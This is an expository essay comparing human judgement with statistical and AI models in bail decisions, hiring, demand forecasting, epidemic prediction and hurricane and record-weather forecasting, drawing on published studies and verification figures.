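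The better judges may also have prevented some misconduct through the conditions they set. They set money bail less often, and more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If those conditions prevented misconduct, part of the judges' advantage over the formula came from their choice of conditions rather than from better predictions, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

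Other overrides seem to reflect pressure. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain as the vote approached, then returned to normal afterwards, with little change in misconduct. How a court presents a prediction also matters. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) reports that adding a recommendation changed judges' bail decisions even though the predictions stayed the same.

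### Hiring managers

The same pattern appears in hiring, where managers can meet the applicants and follow a hunch. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms recruiting for one kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of the workers who left had stayed for 99 days or less, after several weeks of paid training. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. After a location adopted it, new workers stayed about 25% longer.

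Managers could still hire whomever they liked. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant and left a yellow or green one unhired. The exception rate, which is this count divided by the largest number of exceptions possible with those applicants and that many jobs, averaged 22%. Across 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with workers staying 6% to 7% less time, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants.

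Managers might knowingly have hired people who would leave sooner but work faster. However, among the roughly one quarter of workers for whom the firms could supply output per hour, exceptions were not associated with higher output. Comparisons of individual applicants also favored the test. Some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired at the same workplace in a later month. Those rated green who had been passed over for a yellow applicant stayed about 4% longer than the yellow hire, though this estimate is noisy. When a manager had chosen a red applicant instead, the passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the red hire, and the passed-over yellows about 12% longer. These comparisons may overstate the test's advantage somewhat, because they include only passed-over applicants whom a manager eventually hired, and many never were.

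A more serious weakness is that the firms did not record job offers. If every green applicant turns a job down and the manager hires a yellow, the hire counts as an exception even though the manager didn't choose to make one. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis for months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should happen less often, and got similar results. Because they compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, their results don't show that the ideal number is zero. They warn that a manager's impression may be more useful in skilled jobs, or where the manager goes on to supervise the new hire.

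### Sales planners

In many companies, software forecasts next month's demand for each product and a planner then adjusts the figure. Unlike a bail decision, an adjustment can be partly right. It reduces the error if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the software's error. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) give an example in which the software forecasts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650, and actual sales are 580. The adjustment increases the error from 20 units to 70. Lowering the forecast to 570 would have reduced the error to 10.

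Fildes and Goodwin collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. On average, planners adjusted 75% of a company's forecasts, and at the food company they adjusted 91%. At the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Unlike most of the judges, these planners improved accuracy overall, but the effect varied widely between kinds of adjustment.

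Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or did slight harm. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that planners make a large change only when they have solid information, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Many of the small changes seemed to be tinkering. A consultant told them that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts that come up early, before they get tired.

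Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. Over a third of the upward adjustments outside the retailer went in the wrong direction, and Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. If those three companies had banned only upward adjustments, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. Few companies could work under such a ban, since planners often raise a forecast because of a promotion that is missing from the software's data. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) instead built models that correct the planners' bias, removing some of the optimism while still using what the planners know.

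At the retailer, upward adjustments more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. But the planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, which is higher than the most likely demand. Scoring these estimates against actual sales was unfair, although the planners had never defined what they meant by "forecasts".

Later data show a similar pattern. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. That is better than the bail judges' record, but a small benefit for the many hours spent in meetings.

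### When the score itself is wrong

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether admissions officers go along with a model's score, using 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The experiment used two models of similar accuracy, trained on slightly different past data, which put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Officers saw a score from one model or the other, chosen at random. The more favourable score barely changed an applicant's chance of admission, even where the models disagreed widely.

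So the officers did not pass the models' arbitrary differences on to applicants. But they would have produced the same result by ignoring the scores, and the experiment can't show whether their judgement was good because admissions has no agreed right answer.

Child-welfare screeners provide better evidence that people can catch errors. Lee and colleagues cite research by Maria De-Arteaga and others on hotline staff who see a risk score for each family. The screeners were less likely to follow the score when it misestimated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But Lee and colleagues also cite a study by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring a model's recommendations were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones. Screeners may have done better because they know things about a family that don't depend on the score, but the two studies differ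 in too many ways to be sure.

### Extra facts and a changed world

A person who successfully overrides a model may have private information, a fact about the case that the model lacks, such as a promotion planned for next month. Forecasters can add such a fact to the model, because earlier promotions show how much sales tend to rise. Or the person may have recognised that the world has changed, which is harder to add in the same way because the old records contain no examples of the new conditions.

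The bail, hiring and sales studies mostly measure the effect of information that people have and the formula lacks, along with the noise people add when they try to use it. The formulas were still working. The city had updated its bail formula several times and tested it on local defendants, and the hiring test's colour ratings predicted how long workers stayed at every kind of location that Hoffman and colleagues examined. Sales planners were often adjusting for promotions and price cuts, which their companies had been through before.

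Adding private information to a model can still be hard. Angelova and colleagues coded many of the extra facts in the bail reports, including homelessness and aggravating factors, and added them to a model trained to copy the better judges. It performed about as well as the original formula, so it captured almost none of the judges' 1.5-point advantage. Part of that advantage may come from details nobody coded or from the conditions the judges set, but the estimates are too rough to tell. People also have less to add when the formula is better. When the researchers replaced the city's points system with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

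Some evidence shows how people behave when they wrongly believe that things have changed. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after a hearing for an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Such an arrest is rare and reveals almost nothing about the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, with no detectable improvement in misconduct, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Planners made a similar mistake over a longer period. In one company, they refused to fit their software to data more than three years old because "back then the trends were different", and Fildes and Goodwin found no sign that anyone had checked whether this was true.

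False alarms of this kind are damaging because a person who thinks the world has changed will override a whole class of cases at once. In the earlier example of the lender, the model approves the half of applicants with steady jobs and is wrong about 70% of them once the town's largest employer closes. Rejecting the whole group then raises accuracy by 0.5 × (1.4 − 1), or 20 points, even if the loan officer has no skill at judging individual applicants. But if the closure is only a rumour, the model is wrong about just 5% of the group, and rejecting them all lowers accuracy by 45 points. If accuracy is all that matters, overriding the model is worthwhile only if she is right about such changes more than 69% of the time.

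Famous overrides, such as a Soviet officer's decision in 1983 to treat a missile warning as false, can't show how often people reach that mark, because people remember them for turning out well.

The pandemic could have provided a large test, but the bail study stops just as the pandemic begins. The city ended its in-person interviews with defendants in March 2020 and stopped using the formula, so judges no longer had any advice to override. Companies kept forecasting, and Jain's *Benchmarking Forecast Error During Covid-19* describes shoppers switching products, brands and stores so quickly that many firms revised their methods and turned to real-time data. Almost anyone would have noticed that change, so the firms' response doesn't show that their planners forecast better than the software. Testing that would require the software's original forecasts from those months, the planners' adjusted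 versions, and forecasts from the same software refitted each week to the latest sales.

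## Forecasting epidemics: people, simple rules and large models

Epidemics provide a better test, because many forecasters recorded their predictions before the outcomes were known. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a flu forecasting competition almost every year since 2013, and researchers began collecting COVID-19 forecasts in a similar way in 2020. Diseases also sometimes break their usual patterns. A new flu virus spread in the summer of 2009, when flu is normally rare, and at the start of 2020 there was almost no record of how COVID-19 behaved.

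### Google Flu Trends

Each week the CDC estimates what share of visits to American doctors are for flu, but it doesn't publish the estimate until Friday of the following week. Google Flu Trends tried to estimate the current week's share from people's Google searches. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) recount its history in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*. Google's engineers started with 50 million search queries, selected 45 variables and combined them in a weighted sum. They fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2007, and over the following year its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's. However, correlation ignores any constant error, so estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

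Swine flu spread through the summer of 2009. Google's model had learned only from years when flu was common in winter and rare in summer, and its estimates were far too low. In response, Google increased the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50%. One likely reason is that news reports about flu led healthy people to search for it. That would be a concept shift, since the same number of searches now went with fewer visits to the doctor. Google updated the model twice more and closed it in 2015.

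Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates with a rule they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share will equal the one in the latest CDC report. The rule uses one number and has no fitted parameters. From March 2007 to August 2015, its average error was 0.20 percentage points, and Google's was 0.38. These figures use the CDC's final, corrected data, which forecasters don't have when they make the prediction. With the data as first released, the error was 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google. A regression that adjusted the same number with two fitted parameters did about as well as the rule on the final data and slightly better on the first releases, with an error of 0.24.

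The rule used last week's official figure, while Google's model worked from searches, so some of the rule's advantage must come from that extra information rather than from its simplicity. Not every one-number rule does well. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried repeating the figure from the same time in the previous year. It missed swine flu too, and its average error was 0.73, almost twice that of Google's model.

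### Why less data can predict better

A fitted model's expected error splits into the same three parts as the psychiatrist's Brier score:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise here means the variation in outcomes that no model could predict. A model's variance comes from which past cases it happened to be fitted to, rather than from mood, as the psychiatrist's did. Its bias is the gap between the truth and its average prediction across all the samples it might have been fitted to. Adding parameters usually lowers the bias and raises the variance. For a weighted sum, the variance is roughly the noise multiplied by the number of weights and divided by the number of past cases.

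In an invented example, the noise is 4. A crude rule has a bias of 1 and no weights to fit, while a formula with ten fitted weights has no bias.

| Past cases | Crude rule: bias² + variance + noise | Fitted formula: bias² + variance + noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 | 0 + 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 40 | 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 | 0 + 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 200 | 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 | 0 + 0.2 + 4 = 4.2 |

With 20 cases, the crude rule predicts better than the formula, even though only the formula is right on average. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) found something similar in flu data. A small neural network had the lowest error among models that learned only from about three years of hospital admissions, but much larger models often did best on records of flu-like illness going back up to twenty years.

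The other problem is that a model's bias changes when the world does, and more data from before the change can't fix that. Suppose a model has learned from decades of records that flu normally accounts for 1% of doctor visits in summer. If a new virus then arrives, that figure may no longer hold.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | |
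| Seasonal model (%) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Last week's share (%) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |

The recency rule always lags by exactly one week, but this short lag is no advantage in a quiet summer. If the share alternates between 0.8% and 1.2%, the seasonal model's average squared error is 0.04 and the rule's is 0.16, because the rule carries each meaningless fluctuation into the next week's forecast.

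### Ecological rationality

The flu study, which Gigerenzer co-wrote, illustrates ecological rationality, a theory he helped to develop. It holds that no strategy, simple or complex, is good or bad in itself, and that people should judge a strategy by how well it fits the structure of its environment. In Gigerenzer's view, complex algorithms suit stable situations and simple rules suit unpredictable ones. Katsikopoulos and colleagues call this the "unstable-world principle" and cite William Sherden's finding that economists forecast government spending, which is very stable, better than simple rules did, but forecast volatile interest rates worse.

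Some of these rules come from people at work, such as managers at an airline and a clothing firm who treated customers as lost if they had bought nothing for nine months. This rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing firm's, compared with 27% and 25% for a standard statistical model of buying. The two methods tied at an online CD shop. Gigerenzer, in Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, calls the recency rule a "brain algorithm" and says that people in general rely on recent experience only in unstable situations, where the distant past is a poor guide.

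But no person made a forecast in the flu contest. A shorter program beat Google's, much as equal-weight formulas had beaten clinicians. Gigerenzer and his co-authors seem happy with this description. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), they call such rules "psychological AI", after Herbert Simon's idea of making computers smart by using insights into how people decide. The CDC now runs almost the same rule automatically as the baseline in its competition. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) found that only 6 of 23 models beat this baseline in 2021–22.

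People still have to choose the rule, and they don't always choose well. The sales planners who threw out older data without any apparent check were also relying on recency. An epidemic's early growth calls for a different rule. If cases quadruple every week, repeating last week's figure gives a forecast that is 75% too low every time. A rule that extended the latest trend would do much better until the epidemic peaked. The theory is most useful to someone who can tell beforehand which rule will suit the coming week, and the flu study didn't test whether anyone can.

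### Crowds and models in Germany and Poland

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers compared human forecasts directly with those of models. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, asked volunteers to predict weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, from October 2020 to March 2021. Each volunteer gave a central estimate and a spread of likely values, and the researchers averaged these across participants. They compared this crowd forecast with an ensemble, the median of forecasts from other teams' models (five on average).

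They also entered two models of their own. The renewal model assumed that each infected person would keep infecting as many others as at present, so it extended the latest trend. The convolution model predicted deaths from earlier cases, allowing for the delay between them. The main measure was the weighted interval score, a penalty that grows with the width of a forecaster's stated ranges and with how far the outcome falls outside them, so lower is better. The table gives each method's score for forecasts two weeks ahead, divided by the ensemble's score.

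| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of other teams' models | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | not used | 1.22 |

At every range from one to four weeks ahead, the crowd beat the ensemble on cases and lost to it on deaths. The crowd may have done better on cases because it reacted faster to change, as it did in Germany in November 2020, when cases had been rising fast and then stopped rising. Nobody predicted the turn, and the renewal model went on extrapolating exponential growth. The crowd adjusted fastest and the ensemble slowest. Germany had announced a partial lockdown on 2 November and narrowed its testing criteria on 11 November, and Bosse and colleagues suggest that the participants may have known about both. If so, this was a broken-leg case affecting a whole country. Policy changes are a known difficulty for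 the models, and *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which covers the first ten weeks of the same period, concentrated on forecasts one and two weeks ahead because changing restrictions affect these less.

Deaths depend largely on infections that have already happened, so forecasting them depends less on news about next month's rules than on getting the delay between infection and death right. Unlike the crowd, the ensemble captured the December peak in Polish deaths quite well. Bosse and colleagues conclude that people may struggle to intuit exactly how cases relate to deaths.

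People were also much too sure of themselves. The crowd's 90% ranges for cases contained the outcome 55% of the time two weeks ahead and only 38% four weeks ahead. Every method was overconfident about cases, but the crowd's ranges were the narrowest and barely widened for forecasts further ahead. The crowd still did best on cases because its central estimates were closer to the outcome.

The crowd was small. Of the 32 participants, 17 called themselves experts, a typical forecast combined six people's answers, and most people took part only once. The only two who forecast every week also co-wrote the study. The ensemble involved human judgement too, since modellers commonly adjust their models when the output looks implausible. A follow-up in the summer of 2021, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, found that people and the official European ensemble did about equally well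 on both cases and deaths, though the result was sensitive to details of the scoring.

Bosse and colleagues describe an older comparison in which people predicted two ordinary American flu seasons better than computer models did. People did slightly worse than the models on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya in the Americas, where the disease had been largely unknown. This is some evidence against the idea that people do best when a disease is new.

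### The first months of COVID-19

At the very beginning of the COVID-19 pandemic, people could at least answer questions that no public model yet addressed. From February to May 2020, McAndrew and Reich surveyed 41 infectious disease modellers for *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), with about 19 answering in a typical week. They averaged the experts' probabilities. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the average was a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year. A computer model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000. The reported total was 336,802. The experts' central estimates, between 150,000 and just over 250,000, were also too low, but all five of their ranges for this question contained the outcome. The ranges were very wide, and one extended to 1.7 million.

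The same experts had trouble forecasting even a week ahead. In the first four surveys, their pooled estimate of confirmed cases by the weekend was on average 51% too low. Errors of this size are easy to make when growth is exponential. The American total rose from 33,404 on 22 March to 139,061 on 29 March, doubling about every three and a half days. Someone who expected it to double in a week would have been about 50% too low after one week and, had that growth continued, about 75% too low after two. In the later surveys the average error was 2.5%. The experts were receiving weekly feedback by then, but growth had also slowed, which made the task easier.

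All thirteen of the pool's 90% ranges for weekly cases contained the outcome. That record depended on averaging forecasts from people who disagreed, and on using 90% ranges. The pool's 80% range for 22 March ended at 24,180, well below the actual total (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*).

In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts (mostly statisticians, modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists) and 2,086 members of the public. Each person made four predictions about the end of the year and, for each, gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. Outcomes should therefore have fallen outside about 25% of the ranges.

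| | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Outside experts' ranges | Outside public's ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 64% | 90% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 60% | 92% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 58% | 90% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 43% | 80% |

Only the first outcome is a count, and the others are later estimates. The public greatly overestimated the share of infected people who would die, but still expected far too few deaths because they underestimated how far the virus would spread. In a German survey that Recchia and colleagues cite, the public forecast in mid-March how many people would die by the end of the year, and deaths passed the median forecast after 16 days. Expertise helped, but the experts' ranges were still too narrow. Recchia and colleagues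 note that such overconfidence is common but not universal, and that weather forecasters appear to be particularly well calibrated.

### Local knowledge in an Ebola outbreak

Local knowledge might be expected to give people an advantage over models. Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, tested this during the decline of the 2018–2020 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They asked 15 Ebola specialists, many of them working in the affected area, how many cases each district would report in the following month. The specialists could take into account events such as violence or flooding that could cut a district off from the response teams. The two models used only the previous 60 days of case reports, the districts' populations, and either the distances between districts or which ones shared a border.

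The specialists' pooled forecasts had about the same Brier score as the models', and the models tended to be better at ranking districts by risk. In December the specialists gave one district, Mandima, a 72% chance of at least two cases, and it reported none. For January they gave Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases, and it reported 22. The study covered only a few months and a few districts, but it is one of the fairer tests of whether local knowledge makes up for a model's narrow data, and here that knowledge only helped the specialists match the models.

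### AI forecasters of disease

Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that an AI model from Google ranked first at predicting hospital admissions in the 2025–26 American flu season. Of the 39 models in CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), 12 consistently beat a baseline that repeats the previous week's figure in every jurisdiction. The official ensemble came seventh.

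*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) had already described Google's approach, in which a system writes forecasting programs, including hybrids of methods that human teams had submitted to the CDC's COVID-19 collection. On past COVID-19 admissions, its best program had an average weighted interval score of 26, compared with 29 for the official ensemble (lower is better). The flu result is stronger evidence because those forecasts were made before the outcomes were known. However, the CDC classed the entries as statistical, mechanistic, machine-learning or ensemble models, with no category for a human crowd, so the flu result doesn't show that the system outperforms human judgement of the kind Bosse and colleagues measured.

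Turning points remain difficult to forecast. The CDC's ensemble missed both the sharp rise in admissions in late December 2025 and the fall in mid-January. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that although most models beat simple benchmarks, many forecast that serious respiratory infections would start falling in late January, but the decline began in mid-February.

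A simple model can forecast epidemics better than a more elaborate one. Spencer Fox of Northern Arizona University, whose forecasts have won competitions, described his team's model in KJZZ's *This NAU model for predicting flu and other viruses is so effective* (2026). It uses three regularities: a virus tends to return at the same time each year, neighbouring states have similar outbreaks, and a mild or severe season is usually mild or severe everywhere. To Fox's surprise, it did better than models finely tuned to one disease and one place, and his team now also uses it for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The team used judgement to choose the regularities, and a computer applies them the same way every week. But these regularities describe seasonal viruses, and the first would have been wrong in the summer of 2009, when pandemic flu spread outside the usual season.

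## Forecasting record-breaking storms: learned models, physics and forecasters

Weather forecasters can use physical laws as well as past patterns, and those laws still hold when a storm is stronger than any on record. Such a storm is an example of covariate shift, in which the situation is new but the rules for what happens next are the same. A model built on physical laws should therefore forecast record-breaking weather better than one trained on past weather. Recent tests support this for the strongest tropical cyclones, but less clearly for record heat.

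### Three ways to forecast a storm

Numerical weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid, start from the latest observations and solve the equations of motion and heat to calculate how conditions in each part of the grid will change. Two of the best known are the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) model and the American Global Forecast System (GFS). Forecasters often run such a model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions. The resulting set of forecasts, called an ensemble, indicates how uncertain the outcome is.

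A typical AI weather model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, and contains none of these equations. FourCastNet, for example, takes 20 atmospheric variables, predicts their values six hours later, and then uses its own output as the next input. AI models still depend on physics, because most learn from ERA5, a global record that ECMWF made by combining past observations with a numerical model, and most get their starting conditions from a similar process.

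Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) study both kinds of model, as well as consensus aids, which combine several models' forecasts. Every six hours they issue an official forecast of a storm's position and top wind speed up to five days ahead. Because the forecasters draw on the models, comparing the official forecast with the models' forecasts can show what people add, but not how well they would forecast alone.

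### Training a model without strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of how a learned model handles a new situation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They created gray swans by deleting strong storms from FourCastNet's training data, which covered 1979 to 2015. They prepared five versions of the data, trained five copies of the model on each, and tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that were roughly Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale.

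| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random 25%, keeping all the strong storms | About the same |
| Periods with a storm of about Category 3 or above anywhere in the tropics (also 25%) | Much too weak |
| Periods with such a storm in the Western Pacific | For Western Pacific storms, much better than with no strong storms at all, but usually worse than with the full data |
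| Periods with such a storm in the North Atlantic | The same pattern, for North Atlantic storms |

The random removal was a control, and it shows that the third version didn't fail just because it had less data. It also made the most dangerous kind of error, which is to forecast too weak a storm. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours, but the models trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken at first, then slowly recover to about Category 3. When they started from a storm that was already strong, they forecast that it would weaken towards the range in their training data. Nothing in the output indicated that these forecasts were unreliable.

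The usual tests would have missed the problem. The models trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on everyday global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strongest ones. Paths depend mainly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. However, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that another AI model, Pangu-Weather, forecast cyclone tracks better than numerical models overall, but not for rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

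Sun and colleagues measured a storm's strength by its central pressure. The training data without strong tropical storms still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure. These did not help FourCastNet, probably because they draw their energy from temperature contrasts, while a tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Strong cyclones from a different tropical ocean did help. When the training data contained no strong cyclones from the Western Pacific, FourCastNet still forecast that every test storm there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 it did about as well as with the full data.

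This might suggest that the model had worked out the physics of cyclones. To check, Sun and colleagues tested whether its storms obeyed a balance of forces that holds approximately in real ones, above the layer of air nearest the surface:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V

The left side is the inward push of the pressure difference, where g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure and r is the distance from the storm's centre. The right side gives the outward forces on air circling at speed V, one from its curved path and one from the Earth's rotation (f). Within about 200 km of the centre, the model's forecasts broke this balance even when it had trained on the full data. The model could therefore forecast strong storms fairly well without getting their physics right, if it had trained on similar ones.

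Sun and colleagues expect other AI models that learn in the same way to share this weakness. This is still a conjecture because they tested only FourCastNet, which takes less computing power to train than newer models.

### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) compared several existing AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution numerical forecast. It covered the times and places in 2020 where the temperature or wind on land broke the local record for that month, set between 1979 and 2017. With each point on the map counted separately, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

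Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES over the whole year, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking weather at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data. Scoring only the occasions when a record fell can favour a model that predicts records too often, but HRES still did better when Zhang and colleagues also took false alarms into account.

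Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that this comparison was unfair. Each of those AI models gave a single forecast and was trained in a way that favoured the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C. A model that forecasts the average, 39°C, will not predict a record, even though the chance of one is 50%. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it would give 36°C or 42°C. HRES also had much smaller errors on record heat than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. At least part of the gap that Zhang and colleagues found may therefore come from comparing an average with a single simulation, rather than from comparing learned models with physics-based ones.

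Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two AI systems and ECMWF's numerical model. Three days ahead, the AI systems' Brier scores for record heat were 21% and 24% better than the numerical ensemble's. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the numerical ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI systems.

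The size of this advantage depends on which measurements the forecasts are checked against. Against weather stations, the AI systems' Brier scores three days ahead were only 7% and 10% better, and against ERA5, the numerical ensemble sometimes did better. A simple statistical correction also reduced the numerical ensemble's misses to about the AI systems' level, though it then predicted too many records. The study covers only temperature in a single year, and Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI models can forecast cyclones beyond the historical record.

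Their result may fit with the FourCastNet experiment, because a record in one place is often unremarkable somewhere else. London's record temperature would be ordinary on a summer's day in many other cities, and an AI model can learn from those cities, as FourCastNet learned from other oceans. Removing strong cyclones from the whole tropics left the model nothing similar to learn from. As a supporting case, Zhang and colleagues mention that the AI model GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well.

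Most real cyclones do have precedents, and recent AI models forecast them well on average. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The two set up for real-time use improved on ECMWF's numerical ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than worldwide. But some of the old weakness remains. A University at Albany study, described in 中村's *AIの台風予報は、どこまで頼りになるか* (2026), tested Google's cyclone model on storms from June 2022 to May 2026. The model's average wind-speed error was smaller than that of a US government hurricane model, but it tended to forecast storms that were too weak, understated rapid strengthening and gave ranges that were too narrow. The researchers tested an older version, so the current one may do better.

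Physics could also help fill the gap in the training data. Sun and colleagues suggest using physics-based models to generate storms stronger than any on record and training AI models on them. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, show how to make an unprecedented storm from an ordinary one. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the storm turned towards the US East Coast in a weather model, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012. The changes were small, but the simulated storm's central pressure was over 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Both approaches use human knowledge of causes to deal with a new situation, but people supply that knowledge in advance as equations, which a computer then applies.

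### Official forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The NHC checks its forecasts after every season. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 forecasts with the models available at the time, including one from Google DeepMind that the centre had just begun to use. The table shows average errors three days ahead. Every method in a column is scored on the same forecasts (103 for position and 104 for wind in the Atlantic, and 87 for each in the eastern Pacific). HCCA is a consensus aid that weights models by their past performance and corrects their biases. The baseline uses only the storm's recent behaviour and that of past storms.

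| | Position, Atlantic (nautical miles) | Position, eastern Pacific (nautical miles) | Wind, Atlantic (knots) | Wind, eastern Pacific (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 81.4 | 52.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 66.5 | 45.3 | 14.6 | 12.9 |
| HCCA consensus | 87.4 | 57.3 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| ECMWF numerical model | 102.7 | 71.0 | 29.6 | 20.3 |
| GFS | 128.6 | 78.2 | 25.8 | 17.1 |
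| Baseline | 293.5 | 230.9 | 31.0 | 19.3 |

DeepMind's position errors were 18% smaller than the forecasters' in the Atlantic and 14% smaller in the eastern Pacific. Five days ahead, the forecasters were slightly better in the Atlantic and DeepMind was 22% better in the eastern Pacific. The forecasters could consult DeepMind's model and would usually have done better on position by copying it, but it was new that season and they had little evidence of how far to trust it. On wind speed, the forecasters matched the model in the Atlantic and beat it in the eastern Pacific.

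Neither type of model is reliably good at forecasting hurricane wind speed. ECMWF's numerical model was little or no better than the baseline, probably because its grid is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. ECMWF's AI model did no better on wind speed in 2025, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), although its track forecasts were excellent.

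Forecasters have their best record on storms that strengthen suddenly. The NHC defines rapid intensification as a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. One way to score forecasts of it is

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

For storms that intensified rapidly between 2023 and 2025, official forecasts scored higher on this measure than the models available in real time, in both oceans, and correctly predicted a larger share of the cases. This is good evidence that the forecasters' judgement improved the forecasts when storms changed quickly. However, the NHC only began using AI models in June 2025, so the result is little help in judging how forecasters compare with DeepMind's model on these storms.

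The NHC's verification for 2026 is not out yet, but Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives preliminary figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre. In five-day forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's position errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's. On wind speed, HCCA did best, and DeepMind and the forecasters were about level.

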